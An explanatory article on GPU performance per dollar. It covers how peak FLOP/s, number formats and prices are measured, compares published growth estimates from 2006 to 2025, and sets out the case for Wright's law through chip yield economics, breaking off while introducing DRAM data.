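# GPU performance per dollar and Wright's law: what has made computing cheaper, and whether it will continue

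## What performance per dollar means, and the three patterns used to explain it

GPU performance per dollar is the amount of arithmetic that a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do each second, divided by the chip's purchase price. Most AI developers train and run their systems on GPUs, so this ratio largely determines how much computation a given budget buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat it as a conversion rate between money and computing, so the same investment buys a larger training run as the rate improves. Performance per dollar has risen roughly exponentially since 2006. People who study technology have several explanations for the rise, which lead to different forecasts.

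### What a GPU does

Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional graphics, which requires much the same calculation for many pixels at once. In 2006 NVIDIA released CUDA, a system that lets programmers use its GPUs for other work. According to the company's *Introduction* to CUDA, an ordinary processor, or CPU, runs a few tens of instruction sequences in parallel and finishes each one quickly. A GPU runs thousands, each more slowly, but gets much more done in total. Designers use more of a GPU's transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, for arithmetic, whereas in a CPU more of them keep data close at hand and control the order of instructions.

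A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the products, then repeats this with thousands of other sets of weights. This is a matrix multiplication, and because most of the products don't depend on one another, a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. The basic step is the multiply-add (one multiplication, one addition), which NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes as the most frequent operation in modern neural networks. In 2017 NVIDIA began adding special circuits for multiply-adds, called Tensor Cores. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), each first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two four-by-four blocks of numbers, doing 64 multiply-adds in one tick of the chip's clock.

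### FLOP/s and number formats

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. Manufacturers calculate a chip's peak FLOP/s from its design. NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, has 108 processing blocks, each of which can do 1,024 multiply-adds per clock tick on 16-bit numbers. A multiply-add counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, so the chip's peak is 108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or about 312 trillion FLOP/s. At an illustrative price of $10,000, that is about 31 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

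The "16-bit" matters because a chip's speed depends on its number format, which is the number of bits it uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and gives a precision of about seven decimal places, FP16 uses 16, and newer chips also offer FP8 and FP4. Neural networks can tolerate the lower precision of the shorter formats. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, a multiplier for shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and reduce the traffic to and from it. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed, but there are exceptions, such as NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, which is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

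A performance-per-dollar figure therefore means little unless one knows the format. In 2024 NVIDIA presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from a 2016 chip that reached 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 to one that reached 20,000 trillion in FP4. The second figure also relied on sparsity, a shortcut that saves work when at least half of the numbers are zeros. By the rule of thumb, the shorter format accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for another factor of two, which still leaves a gain of about 130-fold from everything else. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to using the thousandfold figure as a guide to the future, since designers can't keep removing bits. Their own estimates follow one format at a time.

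### Peak and achieved speed

Real programs run below a chip's peak speed, partly because of heat. NVIDIA calculates its peak figures at the "boost" clock rate, which a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot and slows down.

Memory is often the bigger constraint, and NVIDIA's figures for the V100, a chip from 2017, show how much it can matter. The V100 can do 125 trillion FP16 operations a second but can fetch only about 900 billion bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do about 139 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. When it runs one layer of a neural network on 512 inputs together, it can fetch each weight once and use it many times. The layer then involves 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. With a single input, the layer involves only one operation per byte, and memory limits the chip to about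 0.9 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak.

Doubling a chip's peak speed without changing its memory would barely help someone whose work resembles the single-input case. Researchers mostly use peak speed anyway, because it lets them compare chips across almost two decades and no single real-world benchmark covers the whole period. That is reasonable for tracking hardware, but if arithmetic improves faster than memory, performance per dollar can rise faster than the useful work people get for their money.

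### Three kinds of price

The "dollar" in performance per dollar is normally the chip's purchase price at launch. This is easy to look up for gaming cards but less certain for data-center GPUs, because NVIDIA typically announces no official retail price for them and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for inflation by converting all prices to 2024 dollars, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues use the prices of the day, which makes progress look somewhat slower.

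A data series built on launch prices also misses later price changes. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 when it came out in March 2025. By August 2026, NVIDIA's own US marketplace listed it at $16,000, amid heavy demand and a shortage of memory chips. The card's peak speed was the same, so its performance per dollar had fallen by almost half.

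Many users rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud provider instead of buying them. The rent has to cover electricity, buildings and the provider's profit as well as the chip, and it changes with supply and demand. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that in October 2026 the provider Nebius raised its list price for an H100, a chip from 2022, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour. Across the market, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The firm invests in AI, so it has an interest in demand appearing strong, though the underlying data come from another company. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but in a shortage their rents can rise even while each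 new generation offers more speed per dollar of purchase price.

The full cost of running the hardware is a third quantity. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for large training runs up to 2023. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network connecting them 17%, leaving about a tenth for energy. With those shares, halving only the price of the chips would cut the total cost by 22%.

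Their estimates also show how much the kinds of price can differ. The hardware that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, but Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the training run at $40 million, because they count only energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Estimates based on cloud rents were on average about twice as high as estimates by this method. They assumed that hardware loses value at a rate derived from the past growth of performance per dollar, so a one-year-old chip counts for about 72% of its original price. Rents in 2026 suggest that the market value of old chips can depart from this rule for a while.

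### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Some studies report an annual growth rate and others a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, so *g* is 0.408, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.342, or about 2.0 years. One can also read the same trend as a falling cost. If a dollar buys 1.408 times as much speed as it did a year ago, a fixed amount of speed costs 1/1.408 of what it did, a fall of 29%.

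A small difference in doubling time can make a large difference over a decade. Performance per dollar grows 32-fold in ten years if it doubles every 2 years, but 16-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, which is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*.

### Three patterns of falling cost

The simplest pattern is an exponential time trend, in which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied a version of this model with random fluctuations to data on 53 technologies, and observed that costs tend to fall exponentially but at a different rate for each technology. They call the pattern a generalized Moore's law. Several other papers just call it "Moore's law", which can be confusing because the original Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore,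 is about the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also distinguishes the claim about transistor counts from the general one about cost and time.

More transistors do not automatically make a chip faster, but for decades the two went together because of Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, their voltage and current shrank in proportion, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without using more power per unit of area. This broke down around 2006, when voltages could not fall much further without the transistors leaking current. The Chip Letter notes that processor performance has since grown more slowly, even as transistor counts have kept rising.

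Wright's law instead ties cost to cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. It holds that each time this total doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20% and a chip costs $1,000 when the industry has made 100,000 of them, it should cost $800 at 200,000 chips and $640 at 400,000. The law doesn't depend on time, so if the factories stopped producing, the cost would stop falling. Each doubling also requires making as many chips as were made in all the years before it, so if yearly output stayed constant, costs would fall more and more slowly.

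Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of airplane costs by Theodore Wright, who attributed the savings to workers gaining experience and getting better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only the manufacture of a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. NVIDIA releases a new design about every two years, so applying Wright's law to GPUs means extending it from manufacturing experience to everything an industry learns as it grows. That extension may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

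The S-curve does not assume a constant rate of improvement. A new technology improves slowly at first, while engineers are still working out how to make it, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches its physical limits. Progress can continue if another technology that does the same job has more room to improve and replaces it, which is called succession. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites a model of this kind by Fisher and Pry, who represented technical advance as a competition in which new products displace old ones. Over a long period, a series of S-curves can look much like a smooth exponential, provided that each successor arrives before its predecessor has been flat for long. The smooth trend can't be used to predict whether the next successor will arrive in time.

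All sides accept that performance per dollar has risen a great deal, but they disagree about the cause, and past prices alone are poor evidence for settling the question. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains that if cumulative production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and the exponential time trend fit the same data equally well. The explanations lead to different predictions when conditions change. If GPU production stopped growing, someone who credits production would expect performance per dollar to improve more and more slowly, while someone who credits time and research would expect it to carry on much as before. For someone who believes in S-curves, the forecast would depend on how close today's chips are to their limits and whether anything is ready to replace them.

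## How fast GPU performance per dollar has grown since 2006

Most estimates published since 2022 put the growth of GPU performance per dollar between 30% and 50% a year. At 30% a year, a dollar buys about 14 times as much performance after ten years, and at 49% it buys about 54 times as much. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measure different things: gaming cards or data-center chips, long or short number formats, and launch prices or estimates of what buyers paid.

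### GPUs of all kinds, 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, analyzed a larger set of GPU speeds and prices than earlier researchers had used. It merged two existing datasets, one of 223 GPUs from the Median Group and one of 413 from Sun and colleagues, and removed the duplicates. It also dropped every card from before 2006, because manufacturers had published no FLOP/s figures for most of them and nobody could tell where the numbers in the data came from. That left 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, with speeds in FP32. Researchers commonly used only 26 of them for machine learning.

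The usual way to measure this growth is to plot the logarithm of each chip's performance per dollar against its release date. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the line's slope gives the growth rate. The best-fit line through the 470 points implies that performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, or grows about 33% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years. This interval reflects only how widely the points scatter around the line, not any error from choosing unrepresentative chips.

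For the 26 machine-learning GPUs, the doubling time was shorter, at 2.07 years, but the small sample made the estimate uncertain (1.54 to 3.13 years). Epoch AI was reluctant to conclude that this hardware improves faster. The older GPUs in the group were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so the trend may partly reflect AI labs starting to buy better-value chips.

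The GPUs with the highest performance per dollar each month improved more slowly than the rest, doubling every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). Epoch AI thought a doubling time of about 2.5 years best described the whole period, and considered anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible. Ajeya Cotra had also assumed 2.5 years in a 2020 forecast of AI progress.

Changes in price hardly affected the result. The speed of the 470 chips doubled every 2.31 years, only a little faster than their speed per dollar, which implies that the typical price rose by about 2% a year. Leaving out GPUs with no recorded price also seems to have made little difference. Epoch AI found almost the same slope when it fitted a line to the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, including those without prices.

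### Why earlier estimates ran from 1.5 to 4.4 years

Researchers had been estimating the trend for two decades by then. Nordhaus (2001) and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) studied CPUs, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) a mix of processors, and the Median Group (2018) and Bergal (2019) GPUs. Epoch AI collected their results, some of which use MIPS (millions of instructions per second), an older measure of processor speed.

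| Estimate | Processors | Measure, per dollar | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | CPUs | MIPS | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | MIPS | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPUs | FLOP/s | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Various | MIPS | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Median Group | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP32 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP32 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
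| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP16 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Bergal | GPUs | FLOP/s in FP16, multiply-adds | 1.8 | 6.1 |

Some of this variation comes from the choice of measure. Sandberg and Bostrom got 1.7 years by counting instructions and 2.3 by counting floating-point operations. Bergal's three figures, all for GPUs, range from 1.8 to 4.4 years depending on the format.

The rest of the disagreement seems to come from weak data. Bergal followed only the best chips at each date, so the 1.8-year figure rests on nine data points, which Epoch AI considered too few to trust. The Median Group's dataset included the doubtful cards from before 2006. Epoch AI also found problems in the group's estimates, which the group has since corrected. The 1.5-year and 4.4-year figures are both for GPUs in FP32, the same quantity that doubled every 2.46 years in the larger sample, so neither deserves much weight today.

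Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a similar rate with newer chips. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for 33 machine-learning chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. The results also show why FP32 is a poor measure of value for AI. In that format, machine-learning chips as a group offered less speed per dollar than ordinary GPUs, and the best value in the machine-learning dataset was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. But AI developers run most of their work on Tensor Cores in shorter formats, and an FP32 series leaves out the speed gained by doing so. An H100, for example, is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32.

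### NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only at the chips that most companies use for AI. Their dataset contains 102 data-center GPUs from NVIDIA, which has over 90% of that market, from the C870 (2007) to the B300 (2025). They found usable prices for 68. They fit the same kind of straight line as Epoch AI but measure speed differently. For each chip, they use the speed of the fastest circuits that support a given number format, so their series switches to Tensor Cores once these support the format (2017 for FP16, 2020 for FP32). Epoch AI keeps Tensor Cores in a separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the two belong together because both kinds of circuit take up the same silicon area, and a designer can remove ordinary circuits to fit in more Tensor Cores.

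| Quantity | Growth a year | Growth a year per dollar | Years to double, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 31.3% | 2.5 |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 9.0% | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% | 9.2 |

The gap between the two growth columns comes from rising prices. Launch prices, which range from $1,300 to $55,000, rose by 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years. Speed grew by 62.3% a year, so performance per dollar grew by 41% a year (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41). Unlike buyers of GPUs in general, buyers of data-center GPUs have therefore seen each new chip come out much faster than the last but also much more expensive. The price trend is the least certain part of this calculation, since time accounts for only 54% of the variation in (log) prices, compared with 91% for FP16 speed.

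Memory bandwidth per dollar has doubled only once every nine years. For work like the single-input example in the previous section, in which the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data, GPU buyers have therefore seen much less progress than the FP16 figure suggests. HBM, the fast stacked memory that NVIDIA began using in 2016, has helped less than one might expect because GPUs that contain it cost more.

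Performance per dollar has also grown slowly for scientists who need 64-bit numbers (FP64). Del Sozzo and colleagues report that among GPUs with few FP64 circuits, FP64 speed per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year. They think NVIDIA has been shifting transistors from FP64 to the shorter formats that AI needs. By 2025 even its top data-center chip, the B300, had few FP64 circuits.

The 40.8% figure for FP16 includes a one-time gain from the addition of FP16 circuits to GPUs. GPUs from before 2016 had no such circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their FP32 speeds instead. The FP16 and FP32 series therefore start at the same value, but by 2025 the fastest chip reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, twice its 1,125 trillion in FP32. The researchers correctly point out that the old chips did handle 16-bit work at 32-bit speed, so the figure fairly describes what FP16 users experienced. It is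 a less reliable guide to how fast GPUs will improve now that they have FP16 circuits.

Their FP32 figure has a similar flaw. From 2020 on, they count a format called TF32 as FP32, but TF32 has only 19 bits, according to Epoch AI, so some of the 31.3% also comes from using shorter numbers.

### What AI companies have bought since 2023

In the two datasets described so far, a GPU that sold by the million counts for no more than one that hardly anybody bought. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It combines quarterly sales estimates for 24 chips with one representative price for each. The list includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which are AI chips but not GPUs, though NVIDIA accounts for most of the spending. For each quarter,

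performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold),

where the sums run over all the chips.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a measure used in US chip export rules. It equals a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 that the US government set in 2022. If a chip supports several formats, the rules use the highest result.

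Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a shorter format from counting as progress by itself. Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8. Its TPP is 16,000 either way. If a manufacturer compared the FP8 speed of its new chip with the FP16 speed of its old one, the advertised speedup would be a factor of two larger than the gain in TPP. A chip's TPP rises only if its speed more than doubles when the number of bits halves, or if it gets faster in a format it already had.

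Epoch AI found that performance per dollar by this measure grew 49% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

A single growth rate describes this period poorly, however. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024. Then NVIDIA started selling Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, and as buyers switched to it, the average began growing fast enough to roughly double every year. Because growth was so uneven, the fitted rate depends a good deal on the start and end dates. Between the first quarter and the last, the average rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, which is about 40% a year rather than 49%. By the end of 2025, Blackwell already made up almost four-fifths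 of spending, and the average was only 2 or 3% higher than in the previous quarter.

Epoch AI also gives figures for individual chips, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. These are the values for the fourth quarter of 2025, except for the H20, which dropped out of the sales data after the third quarter.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100/H200 | 1.00 |
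| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

The H20 is a slowed version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with the export rules. Buyers spent about $4 billion on it in the last quarter of 2024, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to technology. The high values for Google and Amazon are partly due to how Epoch AI priced their chips. Neither company was selling its chips to outsiders in this period, so Epoch AI used what they paid their manufacturing partners, which leaves out most of the profit included in NVIDIA's prices.

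Most of the improvement comes from new generations, because old chips don't get much cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, that made the H100 about 25% better value. The GB200 was about 90% better value than the H100 as soon as it went on sale. But in 2023 the H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, which was by then an old chip selling at a low price. Three years that include one small gain and one large one are too few to establish the long-run rate with much confidence.

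### A worked example: the P100 and the GB300

According to Epoch AI, a GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of a P100, which launched in 2016, and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, in 2025 dollars. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high. Readers can check the 200-fold figure against published speeds.

The P100 does about 19 trillion operations a second in FP16, so its TPP is 19 × 16, or 304. The GB300's TPP is highest in FP4. SemiAnalysis' chip-testing site, *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, lists the B300 at 13,500 trillion operations a second in that format. The GB300 is the same GPU in a system where its rated speed is about 10% higher, or roughly 14,850 trillion. Multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 59,400, 195 times that of the P100.

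The answer changes a great deal if one counts differently:

| Method of comparison | Speed, GB300 relative to P100 | Per dollar, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | about 780 times | about 140 times |
| Operations multiplied by bits (TPP) | about 200 times | about 37 times |
| FP16 operations on both chips | about 130 times | about 24 times |

Comparing raw operations inflates the improvement because it treats a 4-bit calculation as equal to a 16-bit one. TPP still shows more progress than FP16 does because of the B300's unusually large jump in speed from FP8 to FP4, mentioned in the previous section. NVIDIA gave the chip extra capacity for FP4 in particular, and TPP counts that capacity in full.

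This affects the results for 2025. SemiAnalysis lists the older B200 at 9,000 trillion operations a second in FP4. By the rule of thumb, that means 4,500 trillion in FP8, the same as the B300. The B300 is therefore faster only in FP4, and a customer who works in FP8 would pay more for a GB300 than for a GB200 and get more memory but no more speed. Valuing the GB300 by its FP8 speed lowers its performance per dollar from 2.33 to about 1.55 on the scale above, and lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by almost a fifth. How much of the recent acceleration is real therefore depends on how much work AI developers can do in FP4. In 2023 Epoch AI noted that training often used longer formats than the fastest available, because shorter ones can make models less accurate.

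A 37-fold improvement over nine years is 49% a year, and a 24-fold improvement is 42%. Both rates are close to the trends that the larger studies found for the corresponding measures. This is mildly reassuring, but the result of a two-chip comparison can vary widely depending on the chips chosen.

### Why the estimates differ

Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, provides one more estimate, for leading data-center GPUs. Together the recent figures look like this:

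| Estimate | What it covers | Prices | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs, FP32 | Launch prices | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI (2023) | 33 machine-learning chips, FP32 | Launch prices or cloud rents, after inflation | 39% | 2.1 |
| Rahman | Leading data-center GPUs | Server price per GPU, after inflation | 30% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-center GPUs, FP32 | Launch prices, not adjusted | 31% | 2.5 |
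| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-center GPUs, FP16 | Launch prices, not adjusted | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, TPP | Estimated purchase prices, after inflation | 49% | 1.7 |

The FP32 estimates for all GPUs (33%) and for data-center GPUs (31%) are close partly by coincidence. In the general sample, speed grew by about 35% a year while prices barely moved. In the data-center sample, speed grew by 51% a year and prices by 15%. The data-center speeds also include the 19-bit format that is counted as FP32.

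Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found that the price of a given amount of GPU speed fell by about 24% a year. They used a broad database of gaming, workstation and data-center GPUs, and measured speed in FP32 without Tensor Cores. That fall in price would mean that performance per dollar rose by about 32% a year (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32), in line with the other FP32 estimates. However, the components they report, 23% growth in speed and a 1% fall in price, imply growth of only about 24% a year, which would be lower than all the estimates above.

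In the data-center sample, performance per dollar grows about ten percentage points a year faster in FP16 than in FP32. Epoch AI found no such difference in 2022. It estimated an FP16 doubling time of about 2.3 years, but it had FP16 figures for only 91 GPUs, and its interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years is wide enough to be compatible with the later result.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45% if prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting the FP16 figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues would raise it from 41% to about 44%, assuming average inflation of 2.5%. Researchers also disagree about which price index to use. Our World in Data uses consumer prices, which show what else the buyer could have bought with the money. Epoch AI used an index of producer prices in the data industry for its 30% estimate.

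The source of the chip prices can matter much more. Epoch AI has to infer what NVIDIA's customers pay from press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI estimated from the company's accounts that the price was closer to $30,000. For the GB300, Epoch AI uses a range of $38,000 to $49,000.

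Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices in 2026 of $68,035 per GPU for a new server with eight B300s and $40,555 per GPU for one with eight H100s. These prices are more than 50% above Epoch AI's estimates for the chips, though they also cover the rest of the server. But the B300 server costs 1.68 times as much as the H100 server, almost the same ratio as between Epoch AI's chip prices. A consistent source can therefore give a sound growth rate even if its price levels are wrong.

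Mixing chip prices with server prices is riskier. An A100 cost about $10,000 by itself in 2023, but NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 server came out in 2020 at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. Dividing the A100's speed by that per-GPU server price, and the H100's speed by its chip price of $30,000, makes the H100 look 2.6 times as good per dollar. With chip prices for both, as in the spending-weighted series, it is only about 1.3 times as good. The 30% estimate avoids this problem because Epoch AI used one-eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU server for every generation.

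The choice of chips will keep changing as databases grow. Epoch AI's database now covers over 180 AI chips. It includes a chip if someone has used it to train a notable model, if cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, or if the manufacturer clearly designed it for that purpose. Our World in Data draws its chart from this database but includes only GPUs. An earlier version of the chart described the speeds as benchmark results, but Our World in Data now describes them as theoretical peaks.

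### The newest data

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, according to its *Our latest work*. Instead of comparing chips by FLOP/s, the index compares how well they run finished AI models, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, total capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Both totals grew partly because people bought more chips, and neither is per dollar. But if they cover the same chips, the average chip improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic. Peak speed may therefore have understated progress in the past year, although it overstated progress for some users over the longer period that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, when memory fell behind arithmetic.

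None of these growth rates includes Rubin, the NVIDIA generation that follows Blackwell. NVIDIA releases a new generation about every two years, so growth of 49% a year would require each one to offer about 2.2 times the performance per dollar of the last, and growth of 30% would require about 1.7 times. According to Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 offered about 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at release, which is between the two, so the price customers pay for Rubin will strongly affect which rate looks right.

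## The case that making more chips is what makes computing cheaper

Performance per dollar may have grown because chip makers learn by making chips. Each batch gives engineers more data on what goes wrong and how to prevent it, so costs fall as total output grows. In *Disruption and Moore's Law, part 1*, a blog post for the think tank RethinkX, Westfold argues that experience is a more plausible cause than time, because it's easy to see how practice could lower costs but not how the passage of time alone could.

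In Wright's airplane study, manufacturers needed about 20% less labor per plane each time their total output doubled. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on this kind of learning. Firms in his model learn by installing new equipment, and what one firm learns also helps the others, so each invests less than would be best for everyone. Later in the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group plotted the prices of semiconductors and other products against cumulative production and called the results experience curves. It told managers that a company that charges less at first will sell more, gain experience sooner than its rivals and end up with lower costs.

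### The formula and a worked example

Under Wright's law, the cost of unit number *x* is

c(x) = c₁x^(−b),

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling *x* always multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large *x* already is. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, which makes *b* about 0.32.

Suppose that a company has made 10,000 units and the latest one cost $500. With a 20% learning rate, costs develop like this:

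| Cumulative units | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $500 |
| 20,000 | 1 | $400 |
| 40,000 | 2 | $320 |
| 80,000 | 3 | $256 |
| 320,000 | 5 | $164 |
| 10,240,000 | 10 | $54 |

How long this takes depends on how fast output grows. At a constant 10,000 units a year, the first doubling takes one year and the fifth takes 16. If output grows by 50% a year, the cumulative total eventually grows by about 50% a year too, and doubles every 1.7 years. If the cumulative total grows by a factor *G* each year, the unit cost is multiplied by *G*^(−*b*) each year. With *G* at 1.5 and *b* at 0.32, costs fall by 12% a year.

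### What a chip factory learns

A chip factory builds many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, adding the circuits layer by layer. Workers then test the copies, cut up the wafer and discard the chips that don't work. The share that works is the yield, and it enters the cost directly:

cost of a working chip = cost of processing a wafer / (chips per wafer × yield).

Testing and packaging add to the cost, but the factory spends nearly as much on a faulty chip as on a good one, so sales of the good chips have to cover the cost of both.

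Yield depends on defect density, the number of flaws per square centimeter of wafer. A flaw may be a speck of dust or a badly printed line. In the simplest textbook model, flaws land at random and a single one ruins a chip, so the yield is e^(−AD), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the defect density. The table applies this formula to a chip of 8 square centimeters, roughly the size of the silicon in a large data-center GPU, with 60 chips per wafer and an illustrative processing cost of $18,000 per wafer.

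| Defects per square centimeter | Yield | Cost of a working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | $7,360 |
| 0.2 | 20% | $1,486 |
| 0.1 | 45% | $668 |
| 0.05 | 67% | $448 |
| 0.025 | 82% | $366 |

Halving the defect density at the top of the table cuts the cost per chip by 80%, while halving it at the bottom cuts it by only 18%. Real factories do better than this model at high defect densities, because they can often switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Yield learning still saves a great deal early on, but the savings run out, because even a factory with no defects would pay $300 per chip in this model.

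Actual yields have covered most of this range. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that when a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output can be faulty, and that experience can bring this below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip by a factor of nine, about the same reduction as ten doublings of output at a 20% learning rate. They also cite an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

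This learning does not happen automatically, and Irwin and Klenow note that it may require managers to monitor production as well as run it. They quote IBM engineers who periodically compared the causes of faulty chips at a German plant and an American one, so that a fix at either plant soon reached the other.

Chipmakers also learn to process more wafers with the same machines, by shortening steps and reducing breakdowns. This spreads the high cost of the machines over more wafers. A new chip factory costs on the order of $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). If the owner writes that off over five years and processes 500,000 wafers a year, the factory adds $8,000 to the cost of each wafer. At 600,000 wafers a year, it adds about $6,700.

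Equipment use can also rise simply because orders do. Irwin and Klenow's paper includes estimates from the American chip makers' association that put capacity use between 43% and 78% from 1978 to 1992. At the bottom of that range, the fixed cost per wafer is 1.8 times as high as at the top. Anyone who estimates a learning rate during a boom may therefore count savings from fuller factories as savings from experience.

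### Evidence from memory chips

For years, people who wrote about semiconductors put the learning rate at 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced this number through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 study by the US Commerce Department. The Commerce Department had compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, without accounting for anything else that could have affected prices.

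Irwin and Klenow had much better data. They obtained data on quarterly shipments by 32 firms, along with average prices, for seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The data cover 1974 to 1992, and the chips range in capacity from about 4,000 bits to 16 million.

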